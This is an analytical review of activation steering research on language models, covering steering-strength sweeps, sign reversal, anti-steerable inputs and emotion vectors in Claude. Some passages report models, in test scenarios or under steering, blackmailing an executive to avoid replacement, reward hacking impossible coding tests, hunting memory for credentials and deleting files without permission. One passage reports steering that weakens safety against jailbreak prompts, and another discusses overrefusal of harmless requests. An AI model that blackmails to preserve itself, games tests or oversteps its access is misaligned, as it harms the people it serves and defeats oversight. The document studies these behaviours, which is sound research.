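Cao and colleagues counted how many of 313 replies scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. All 313 did at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3, and only 4 did at strength 5. They say these results do not establish a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change in the model's behaviour at some critical strength.

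The share of coherent replies fell by 80 percentage points between strengths 1 and 3. The three counts are consistent with either a decline over the whole interval or a collapse within a small part of it. They rule out a logistic curve, the simplest smooth curve, because one drawn through the counts at 3 and 5 would put about 260 replies above the cut-off at strength 1, not all 313. The fall was therefore steeper in log-odds between strengths 1 and 3 than between 3 and 5. Many other continuous curves would still fit.

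The cut-off at 50 can also make a gradual decline look abrupt, so a test with a finer grid of strengths between 1 and 3 should include average scores as well as counts.

### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues separate the concept from the quality of the text without judging any generated replies. They take a prompt and two fixed answers, A₊ and A₋. For a restaurant review, A₊ might praise the food and A₋ might complain about it. From the probabilities that the steered model gives to these answers, they compute

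preference = log[P(A₊)/P(A₋)]

utility = log[U/(1 − U)], where U = P(A₊) + P(A₋).

Suppose the unsteered model gives A₊ a probability of 0.03 and A₋ a probability of 0.01. Preference is then 1.1 and utility is −3.2. If steering lowers these probabilities to 0.009 and 0.0001, preference rises to 4.5 while utility falls to −4.7. Steering has made praise more likely relative to complaint, even though the model is now less likely to write that particular piece of praise.

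In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference was roughly linear in α near zero, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero, declined on both sides and eventually levelled off. Small interventions sometimes increased it slightly.

Preference can stay high at strengths where generated text would be useless, because the model is scoring a fixed answer and the words before each token are always intact. When the model writes freely, a bad token becomes part of the context for the next, and errors can accumulate. Judged replies can therefore follow an inverted U even if the preference curve never turns down.

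However, utility is a narrow measure of quality because it covers only two of the acceptable answers. A model that switched to a third, equally good review would have lower utility without writing any worse.

Xu and colleagues explain both curves with an activation manifold, the region in which activations from ordinary inputs concentrate. They assume that later layers handle activations less reliably the further steering takes them from this region. For positive strengths, they describe the loss of reliability with a factor

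D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)²/L]^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, and L and p set how quickly reliability declines. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The two curves are then

preference = (kα + c)·D(α) + b

utility = u·D(α) + b′

with k, c, b, u and b′ also fitted to the data. Steering acts on preference directly through kα, but on utility only through D.

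The formula for preference allows several shapes. At large α, the term kα·D(α) is proportional to α^(1 − 2p). If p is greater than ½, preference rises and then falls back towards b. If p is exactly ½, it levels off, and if p is smaller, it keeps growing. An inverted U would therefore fit the account, but so would the flat curves that Xu and colleagues observed.

The formulas fit with an R² above 0.95 in most settings, but the preference curve has nine adjustable constants over both signs, so a good fit is not surprising. A harder test is to fit the constants on one set of examples and predict the curve for another. For vectors made from average differences, the R² for preference was between 0.75 and 0.99 in five of six cases. In the sixth it was −0.14, worse than predicting the average value everywhere.

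No experiment measured the distance between a steered activation and the manifold. Xu and colleagues infer the loss of reliability from the same curves they use it to explain, and another kind of damage could produce curves of the same shape.

### Angle and norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, so a single strength controls two things at once. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, control them separately. If r is the norm of the activation, s the steering direction and u the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s (both of length 1), the steered activation is

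β·r·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·u).

Here γ is the cosine similarity between the steered activation and the steering direction, and β multiplies the norm. Ordinary steering can't vary the two independently. If an activation is perpendicular to s and the added vector is as long as the activation, then γ = 0.71 and β = 1.41. The same added vector turns a longer activation less, so one value of α produces different angles at different tokens.

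They first checked whether seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters represent truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in the direction or the norm of their activations. Classifiers given activations rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as those given the originals, while classifiers given only the norm were close to chance.

The norm still affected how well the steered model predicted text. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity on Wikipedia articles by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all tested values of β. The method uses two parameters because γ mostly determined the effect on the concept, while β changed how much strong steering worsened text prediction.

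Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm leaves more room for information about the context. Turning an activation to γ = 0.7 at constant norm shrinks the part perpendicular to the steering direction to 71% of the activation's original length, and β = 1.2 raises this to 86%. Ordinary addition does not change that part. But the next layer normalises its input, so it receives nearly the same vector with or without the increase in norm. A longer activation is also harder for later layers to change, so the larger norm might help by weakening their response to an unusual input.

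Larger activation norms do not explain the collapse under ordinary steering, the method used in the 50-behaviour study. Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector and then rescaled each activation to its original norm, but performance hardly changed. Rescaling should have helped considerably if larger norms were the main problem.

In another experiment, they kept γ and the norm fixed and turned u away from its original direction. Perplexity rose, and it rose more when they turned u towards directions in which activations vary a lot than towards random ones. If only distance from the manifold mattered, we would expect perplexity to rise less towards the high-variance directions, because ordinary activations spread out mainly along them. The test is not decisive, since perplexity on a fixed text can rise without the model writing any worse.

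### A wider operating range

The range of usable strengths also depends on which tokens the intervention changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. One method added the same vector to every token, with a strength of 1 equal to the average separation between good and bad examples along the steering direction. Two other methods changed a token only if its component along that direction fell below a threshold. One moved such tokens to a fixed target, and the other reflected them across the threshold.

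At their best settings, the three methods restored honesty to similar levels, with scores of about 62 to 77 and coherence of 87 to 89. Small changes in layer or strength sharply reduced the uniform push's performance, while the selective methods worked over a wider range of settings. This makes sense if much of the damage comes from pushing tokens that need no correction, because a stronger uniform push moves those tokens further too.

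Uniform steering also lowered scores on three benchmarks of general ability, even at settings that Herbster and colleagues had chosen for high coherence. Their coherence score covered fluency, structure and grammar, so a wrong answer could still score well.

### A good curve for the wrong set of behaviours

Steering can make a behaviour related to the target worse while leaving fluency and general ability intact. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, call the absence of such side effects specificity and distinguish three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviours, and robust specificity means that it also preserves those behaviours on unfamiliar inputs.

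Their main example is overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these while it continues to refuse harmful requests. To encourage this, Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests among the positive examples for the vector. They then tested harmful requests both on their own and after jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying. These are the results for average-difference vectors, before and after steering:

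| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety after jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention looks useful in the first two columns, with a small drawback, but safety under jailbreak prompts halved. General knowledge, mathematics and fluency did not decline significantly with these vectors in any of the four models. Four other ways of building the intervention also reduced safety under jailbreak prompts in every model, though by different amounts.

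The procedure for choosing α could not have prevented this, because it didn't use jailbreak prompts. Goyal and Daumé tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and kept the one with the largest difference between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. The results cover only the chosen strengths, so they don't show whether a lower strength would have kept most of the benefit with less harm.

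At layer 20 of the Qwen model, harmful requests with jailbreak prompts had activations close to those of harmless requests. This may explain where the damage appeared, since a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would also make it more willing to answer harmful ones with jailbreak prompts.

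## Reversing the sign of a steering vector

Bas and Novak steered in one direction only. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested both directions on 40 sets of questions, using contrastive activation addition, the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues. In every set, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on some questions, and in several sets on almost half.

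### Steerability as a slope

Each question offers two answers, one of which matches the behaviour under study. A question about short-sightedness, for example, might offer ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. To build a vector, Tan and colleagues made two copies of each training question, one ending with the letter of the matching answer and one ending with the letter of the other answer. They took the difference between the activations at those two letters and averaged it over the questions. They randomised which answer was A and which was B, so that the vector would not simply represent a letter.

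On the test questions, they added αv at the last token. They recorded m(α), the logit difference in favour of the matching answer, at strengths of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the least-squares line through these seven points. Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero, the slope simplifies to

s = [0.5·(m(0.5) − m(−0.5)) + (m(1) − m(−1)) + 1.5·(m(1.5) − m(−1.5))] / 7

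The formula contains only differences between opposite strengths, so steerability depends on the odd part of the response and ignores the even part. These three invented curves therefore have the same steerability:

| Curve | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Flat for positive strengths | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
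| Rises, then falls | −3.75 | −2 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |

Subtracting the vector works on all three curves, but adding it works at every strength only on the straight one. On the last curve, adding it at a strength of 1.5 makes the behaviour less likely than it is without steering. The fitted line accounts for 100%, 79% and 57% of the variation in the three curves, so reporting R² beside the slope would give readers some indication of a bend.

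Averaging over inputs can hide even more. The slope for a dataset is the average of the slopes for its inputs, so a few strong responses can outweigh many weak reversals. Here are five invented inputs with perfectly straight curves:

| Input | m(−1.5) | m(0) | m(1.5) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | −4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
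| 5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Average | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The average is a straight line with a slope of 1, although the vector moves three of the five inputs the wrong way.

### Anti-steerable inputs

When almost half of the questions are anti-steerable, the result is hard to interpret, because a vector unrelated to the behaviour would also favour the matching answer on about half of them. But in some datasets where steering worked poorly, the slopes formed two clusters, which suggests that something about the inputs determined the sign of the slope.

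One such factor was the label of the matching answer. Tan and colleagues found that steering worked better in some datasets when the matching answer was A, and in others when it was B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", there was a similar bias, usually towards "Yes". Suppose that each unit of strength raises the matching answer's logit by 1 and also raises B's logit by 1.5, whether or not B matches. The slope is then 2.5 when B is the matching answer and −0.5 when A is. If each letter is the matching answer half the time, the average slope is 1, as it would be without the bias, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable. These label biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

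In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 of the datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the two models that Tan and colleagues used. Braun calls an input anti-steerable if adding the vector lowers the logit difference below its unsteered value. About a third of the inputs were anti-steerable by this definition, with shares between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. An input that followed the last curve in the first table would have a positive slope, but its logit difference would be lower at α = 1.5 than without steering, so the two definitions would classify it differently.

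### Predictors in the training data

The cause seems to lie largely in the data. Tan and colleagues also tested a second model, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and the datasets' steerability in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.77. Braun therefore looked for predictors of steerability in the activations used to build the vectors.

Braun measured the cosine similarity between each training pair's activation difference and the average difference. Datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The same was true of datasets whose positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering direction.

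The link with effect size is partly built into the method. If every difference has length r and their average cosine similarity with the vector is c, the vector has length rc. Halving c halves the vector's length, so α = 1 moves the activation half as far even if the direction is just as good. The link with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because shortening a vector shrinks its effects but should not reverse them if the response is roughly linear.

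Agreement is also easy to increase without improving the vector. Braun built vectors from seven types of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. These additions made the training differences agree more, probably because the same added text contributed the same difference to every pair. But no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and with each type, between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable. Agreement can still help predict which behaviours can be steered well when the prompts have the same format.

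Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

where each total adds up the variances along all dimensions. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which corresponds to 58% of the variation, and it was nearly as high after they controlled for dataset or layer. Agreement between differences did almost as well. The number of dimensions that the differences effectively occupied was a poor predictor.

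To find out why the ratio works, they created artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the averaged vector matched that direction, but only a weak one with the number of other active features. A simple calculation makes the strong correlation plausible. Suppose the noise in each example is independent and the true squared distance between the two averages is 1% of the total variance. With 100 training pairs, noise adds as much squared length to the vector as the concept does, so the vector's cosine similarity with the true direction is 0.71. If the squared distance is instead 10% of the variance, the similarity is 0.95.

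In the real models, vector length also confounds the correlation, because a longer average difference raises both the ratio and, at a given α, the size of the push. Vector length may also have hidden any such relationship in Bas and Novak's average trait scores.

These statistics describe whole datasets and do not identify the inputs on which steering will go wrong. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined individual prompts on which steering failed to make the target the model's top prediction. In the most common type of failure (30% to 90% of cases), the unsteered activation lay on the negative side of the steering direction. These prompts are not necessarily anti-steerable, because steering may have made the target more likely without making it the top prediction.

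### Vectors that are backwards for most inputs

Sometimes a steering vector has the wrong sign for the dataset as a whole. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) built vectors from the outputs of single attention heads. Some of these vectors separated positive from negative examples well, but adding them made the behaviour less common and subtracting them made it more common. They found such inverted vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B.

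Their definition uses a signed sweep as a test. Within the range of strengths that leaves the output intact, they take the highest average score at any negative strength or zero, subtract the lowest at any positive strength or zero, and require the difference to exceed a threshold. A vector that damages the behaviour under both signs could also meet this condition, since the highest score could be the one at α = 0. They therefore also require a strong negative rank correlation between the score and α.

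So good separation does not guarantee the right sign. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) similarly proves, within its own model of concepts, that the observable difference vector does not determine the sign of the effect. Torop and colleagues instead check the sign by steering one head and observing others in later layers. If the vector is inverted, the later heads' outputs shift as if the concept were absent. Using this response to decide when to flip the sign improved an existing method of steering attention heads in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

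### Curvature and sharp directions

Flipping the sign is less useful if much of the effect does not depend on it. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute unreliable steering to a small part of the vector to which the model is unusually sensitive. They choose a target token that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define the loss L as the average of −log p(target) when the model runs with the vector added. If ε is a small extra push along a direction u of length 1, then

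change in L ≈ ε·(slope of L along u) + ½ε²·uᵀHu

Azizi and colleagues define the steering Hessian H as the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the steering vector. The curvature along u is uᵀHu. They call the 15 eigenvectors of H with the largest absolute eigenvalues the sharp directions.

The main part of the curvature is α² times the variance, under the model's predicted probabilities, of the logit changes caused by a push along u. This variance corresponds to the variance of M, which determines the rise in cross-entropy in the solvable model. Along a sharp direction, later layers turn a small push into logit changes that differ widely among the likely tokens.

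Azizi and colleagues estimated H from 12 prompts at a time for 36 combinations of three models (7 to 8 billion parameters), four behaviours and three layers. The sharp directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared norm. When they isolated this component, rescaled it and steered with it at ten strengths from 0.25 to 5, the effect went in the wrong direction on 53% to 100% of inputs.

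That count overstates the evidence for reversal. An input counts as wrong if the steered model gives the target token a lower probability than a token for the opposite behaviour, whatever the probabilities were before steering. If steering raised the target from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowered the opposite token from 0.30 to 0.25, the input would still count as wrong. Random directions scored between 60% and 86% in most conditions, so many of the inputs probably favoured the opposite token before steering. Some results exceed that range, such as 100% at all three layers for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. But the token-level sweep included no negative strengths, so it can't show whether reversing the vector's sign reverses the effect.

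The tests on generated text are more convincing because they include an unsteered baseline. Removing the sharp part leaves a vector almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but the cleaned vector steered better in all 25 conditions tested. For refusal, where the vector should make the model refuse harmful requests more often, the experimenters also tried the original vector with its sign reversed:

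| Refusal rate at α = 5 | Unsteered | Original vector | Reversed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% |

Both signs reduced refusals. The odd parts of the effect, which flip with the sign, are −12 and −7 percentage points. The even parts, which are the same for both signs, are −22 and −31, so most of the change did not depend on the sign. The cleaned vector raised the Qwen rate to 98%. Reversing the original vector made results worse in 6 of 10 conditions in tests of honest disagreement with misconceptions.

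The formula for curvature helps explain this, because its second term contains ε², so a strongly curved direction can raise the loss with either sign. Steering with the sharp part alone also produced incoherent text in 70% to 100% of these replies. This may add to the effect, since the scoring relied mainly on refusal phrases and would usually count incoherent text as a failure to refuse. Torop and colleagues may have had more success with flipping because their definition includes only vectors whose effect follows the sign fairly consistently.

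### Two designs with negative strengths

Ismail and colleagues call their signed sweeps bias response curves. In one experiment on GPT-2 Small, they added the reassurance vector at layer 3 and used a random vector and a vector orthogonal to the reassurance vector as controls. At layer 6, the logit difference in favour of the reassuring reply rose with α but stayed flat for both controls. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unsteered predictions stayed low at the last layer and was about the same for both signs.

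The controls rule out the possibility that any small push would have this effect, but the reassurance vector could still raise the logit of option A without representing reassurance. The reassuring reply is always option A in the dataset, and the vector is the average activation after choosing A minus the average after choosing B. Swapping the letters would test this simpler explanation, which random or orthogonal vectors cannot reveal. The random control may also have been a weaker push, because it has length 1 while the formula for the reassurance vector does not rescale it.

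The other two readouts add little support. Divergence has its minimum of zero at α = 0, so any weak push should raise it by similar amounts whether α is positive or negative. Low divergence in one next-token prediction also does not establish that longer text would stay fluent. Ismail and colleagues report a tipping point near α = 0, which means that the unsteered model had almost no preference, so a small push along any direction with a nonzero slope could tip it.

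Jalal-Kamali built the steering vector from behaviour that occurred naturally. Llama 3.3 70B had asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of 100 prompts. Using half of the prompts, Jalal-Kamali took the average activation for those that led to a question and subtracted the average for those that didn't. The sweep from 0% to 86% comes from testing the vector on the other half.

The α = 0 run, which measured drift from the original server, matched it on 48 of the 50 individual labels. Changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the overall rates, and a label that changed for reasons unrelated to steering would look like a response to the vector.

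The significance tests also show how individual prompts moved, because McNemar's exact test uses only the prompts whose label changed. At α = 12 the reported p-value is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which equals 2 × (½)²³, so 23 prompts switched to clarifying questions and none switched away. At α = −12 it is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × (½)²⁰, so all 20 clarifying questions disappeared and no new ones appeared. Labels are coarser than logit differences, though, so a prompt that already asked a question at α = 0 could have become slightly less likely to do so at α = 12 without changing its label.

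The sweep had no random control, but a separate experiment did. Jalal-Kamali removed the component along the vector from every layer, which cut the number of clarifying questions across 50 prompts from 21 to 9, while removing the component along a random direction cut it only to 19. When the two halves of the prompts were swapped, removing the vector's component cut the number from 23 to 5, and removing the random one left it at 23. These results show that the direction matters to the model's ordinary behaviour, but not what adding a random vector of length 12 would have done, since removing a component along a random direction usually changes the activation much less than that.

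### Why a reversed vector may fail

Subtracting a vector can fail to reduce a behaviour even if adding it works well. The behaviour may already be near its floor, just as a ceiling can limit positive steering. A researcher can deal with this by using log-odds or by starting from inputs that already show the behaviour.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) tests reversals from such a starting point. It subtracts, on the target prompt, an intervention that moves the model from its response to a source prompt towards its response to the target prompt. The reversal passes if the resulting response is at least twice as far from the target response as from the source response. On the task about which of two people receives an object, all ten runs passed with each of three ways of choosing the intervention. On refusal, the responses to increasing doses had been in the right order,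 but none of 24 runs passed in either of two modes, so correct ordering does not guarantee that subtracting an intervention will reverse its effect.

Subtracting a vector for short-sightedness should favour patience, because the training pairs contrast the two. Other concepts, such as talking like a pirate, have no clear opposite, since there are countless ways not to talk like a pirate. If the negative examples are generic text, as in the experiments of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, subtracting the vector moves the model away from the concept without specifying what should replace it. A fair test is then whether the concept becomes rarer. Requiring an opposite to appear is stricter, and for some of the emotion vectors found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it may not be clear what the opposite would be.

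The vector itself may be unstable, meaning that another sample of training examples would give a different direction. *Same recipe, different curves*, by bamdad, describes one practitioner's test of formality in Mistral 7B. The response was nearly flat under both signs, and vectors extracted from different subsamples had cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. Re-extracting the vector from another sample is an easy way to check for this problem. Jalal-Kamali's vectors from the two halves of the prompts had a similarity of 0.82. For most of Braun's datasets, a vector needed about 150 training pairs to reach a similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. A stable vector can still have a consistent bias, such as one towards a particular answer letter.

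General disruption can also outweigh the part of the effect that depends on the sign. Random pushes help detect this disruption. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, both signs at a strength of 8 had significant effects in the intended directions relative to a random push, but only the negative one differed significantly from no steering. At 32, the random push alone lowered the rate of the target category by 7.8 percentage points. Such disruption makes a negative push look more effective and hides part of the gain from a positive one.

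One random direction gives only a rough estimate of this background. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses eight random directions at the same strength, and counts an effect only if it is at least 3.5 standard deviations from their average effect in the intended direction. A test against zero would be too lenient, because with enough trials even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant, while adding trials does not shrink the spread among random directions.

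## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When researchers at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions such as anger and calm, they saw a strong push replace the action they were counting with a different one. This may happen whenever a model has many possible actions, such as sending emails or editing code. When a question has only two answers, any probability that one answer loses goes to the other.

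### 171 vectors from short stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. There were 171 emotion words, 100 topics and 12 stories per topic for each word, or about 205,000 stories in all. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion i is

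eᵢ = aᵢ − ā

where aᵢ is the average for that emotion's stories and ā is the average over all the emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. Most of the experiments use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The same ā is subtracted from every vector, so the 171 vectors add up to zero. Before any rescaling, subtracting "calm" is therefore the same as adding the other 170 vectors. A reversed emotion vector isn't designed to point towards a single opposite emotion, although it may resemble one. The words whose logits the "calm" vector lowers most include "desperate" and some expletives, so subtracting it favours agitated language. The words whose logits the "angry" vector lowers most include "exciting" and "adventure", which are not obvious opposites of anger.

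The researchers also varied the input to check that the vectors respond to meaning. In one prompt, the user had taken a dose of Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activation along the "afraid" vector increased and activation along the "calm" vector decreased.

The study measures steering strength as a fraction of the average residual-stream norm at the steered layer, which doesn't show how large an intervention is relative to an emotion's natural scale.

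### Preferences at a single strength

The first steering experiment used 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between two activities at a time and saw each pair in both orders, which balances out any preference for the letter A. The researchers used these choices to compute Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen, so Elo is a form of log-odds.

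They then measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model read about each activity. Activation along "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation along "hostile" at −0.74. To test for a causal effect, they steered at strength 0.5 across several middle layers, but only on the words describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. Against an activity whose score stays the same, the increase multiplies the odds of being chosen by 3.4 and the decrease divides them by 5.7.

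Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering on preferences had a correlation of 0.85 with each emotion's earlier correlation with preferences, measured without steering. General disruption can't easily explain this, because steering at the same relative strength raised or lowered preferences depending on the emotion. But the 35 results are not independent, because the vectors share a strong axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. The researchers also chose emotions that covered the full range of earlier correlations, which tends to increase a correlation coefficient. The experiment used only one strength, so it can't show how the effect varies with strength.

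### Anger and the switch to another action

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes tests of more complex behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

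Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. A single scale from calm to agitated can't account for these results, because subtracting "calm" and subtracting "nervous" should then have opposite effects.

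With the "anger" vector, blackmail rose at moderate strengths and fell at high strengths, where the model revealed the affair to the entire company and so destroyed its own leverage. Its behavior had moved further from its unsteered behavior, even though it blackmailed less often.

The solvable model from earlier produces the same shape if we treat actions as tokens. Suppose the unsteered model blackmails in 22% of runs, exposes the affair in 1% and does neither in 77%. Suppose also that each unit of strength adds 1 to the logit of blackmail and 2 to the logit of exposure, and leaves the logit of doing neither unchanged.

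| α | Neither | Blackmail | Exposure | Any use of the affair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 0 | 77% | 22% | 1% | 23% |
| 2 | 26% | 55% | 19% | 74% |
| 4 | 2% | 28% | 70% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 100% |

In this invented sweep, blackmail is about equally rare at both ends, but the model almost always leaves the affair alone at α = −2 and almost always exposes it at α = 6. The last column, which counts both blackmail and exposure, rises throughout. Without reading the replies, an experimenter who recorded only blackmail might wrongly conclude that strong steering had stopped working, or that it had damaged the model as it did in the sweep of 50 behaviours.

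### A sweep with two readouts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describes a case where researchers measured both actions at every strength. An early version of the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and began searching the computer's memory for them. The researchers resampled this episode while steering along a sparse-autoencoder direction for "unsafe and risky code".

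Both signs reduced the search for credentials. With negative steering, the model carried on with the task by ordinary means, while with positive steering it more often refused to continue because the task was unsafe. This happened at strengths well below those that degrade the text. The refusal rate shows that the two signs had quite different effects, but from the search rate alone, the effect would seem largely independent of sign, which usually suggests disruption. In some other settings, moderate positive steering increased the unwanted action and higher strengths led to refusals instead, much like the anger curve.

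The researchers suggest that the direction represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. A weak push would then make the action more likely by activating the concept of it, and a strong push would trigger refusal. In support, they note that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this direction all represent unpleasant, intense emotions. But the similarity is weak: even the closest three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the direction, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length.

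The same system card shows that the effect of calm emotions depends on the situation. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made an early version of Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, while adding frustration or paranoia made it less likely to do so. The pleasant emotions also made the model stop to deliberate less often, which may explain the difference. If nervousness also encourages hesitation, this would fit the finding that subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail in Sonnet 4.5.

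For these emotion vectors, Anthropic reports the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This difference is twice the odd part of the response to steering, so any effect that is the same for both signs cancels out. The "unsafe and risky code" direction could therefore score close to zero even though it strongly affects behaviour.

### Equal cheating, different text

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The test lists shared a mathematical property, so a shortcut could pass every test without working on lists in general. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

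Anthropic found that adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Subtracting "calm" increased reward hacking about as much as adding "desperate" did, but with "calm" subtracted, the model's reasoning contained outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and celebrations when the tests passed. With "desperate" added, the reasoning was sometimes methodical, with no visible emotion.

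The outbursts are unsurprising, since subtracting "calm" directly makes agitated words more likely. The composed reasoning under "desperate" is harder to explain this way, because that vector raises the logits of words such as "desperate" and "urgent". It presumably increased cheating through its effect on later layers, not just by making those words more likely. Someone who looked for signs of distress in the text would miss this composed cheating.

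A vector that improves one behaviour can worsen another that the test does not measure. Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, notes that the "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating but also led to sycophancy, or agreeing with inaccurate statements. *The geometry of yes* points out that suppressing pleasant emotions instead reduces sycophancy but makes replies harsher.

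### Replications in open models

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, with 100 trials per condition and a single strength of 0.05:

| Condition | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| "Calm" added | 82% |
| No steering | 86% |
| "Desperate" added | 89% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 91% |

The order matches the results for Claude, but the baseline was so high that the rate could rise by only 14 points. It had plenty of room to fall, yet adding "calm" lowered it by only 4 points. With 100 trials per condition, chance alone could easily produce differences of this size.

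The project's code may also never have added the vector. It skips the intervention whenever a pass through the model contains no more tokens than the prompt, and with the caching that language models normally use, each pass after the first contains a single token. The scoring also could not detect a switch like the one under "anger", because it treated words such as "expose" and "leak" as signs of blackmail.

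*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a signed sweep on Gemma 3 12B. Its author built one direction from 20 pairs of sentences, with desperation at the positive end and calm at the negative end, and scored coherence separately:

| Strength | Blackmail | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 73% |
| −1 | 13% | 100% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 7% |
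| 2, four random directions | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail rate was zero at both −2 and +2, so the odd part of the effect (half the difference between the two rates) was also zero. But most replies at −2 were coherent, while almost none at +2 made sense. Random directions at the same strength made every reply incoherent, which suggests that steering toward calm at −2 had a more specific effect.

The evidence is weaker for desperation. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. All the rates are consistent with 15 runs, and if that was the number, the rise from 67% to 80% is a difference of two replies. The fall to 13% at −1 is unlikely to be chance, but there was no random control at that strength. A control is needed because a random push reduced blackmail as much as the vector being tested in an earlier experiment in the same project.

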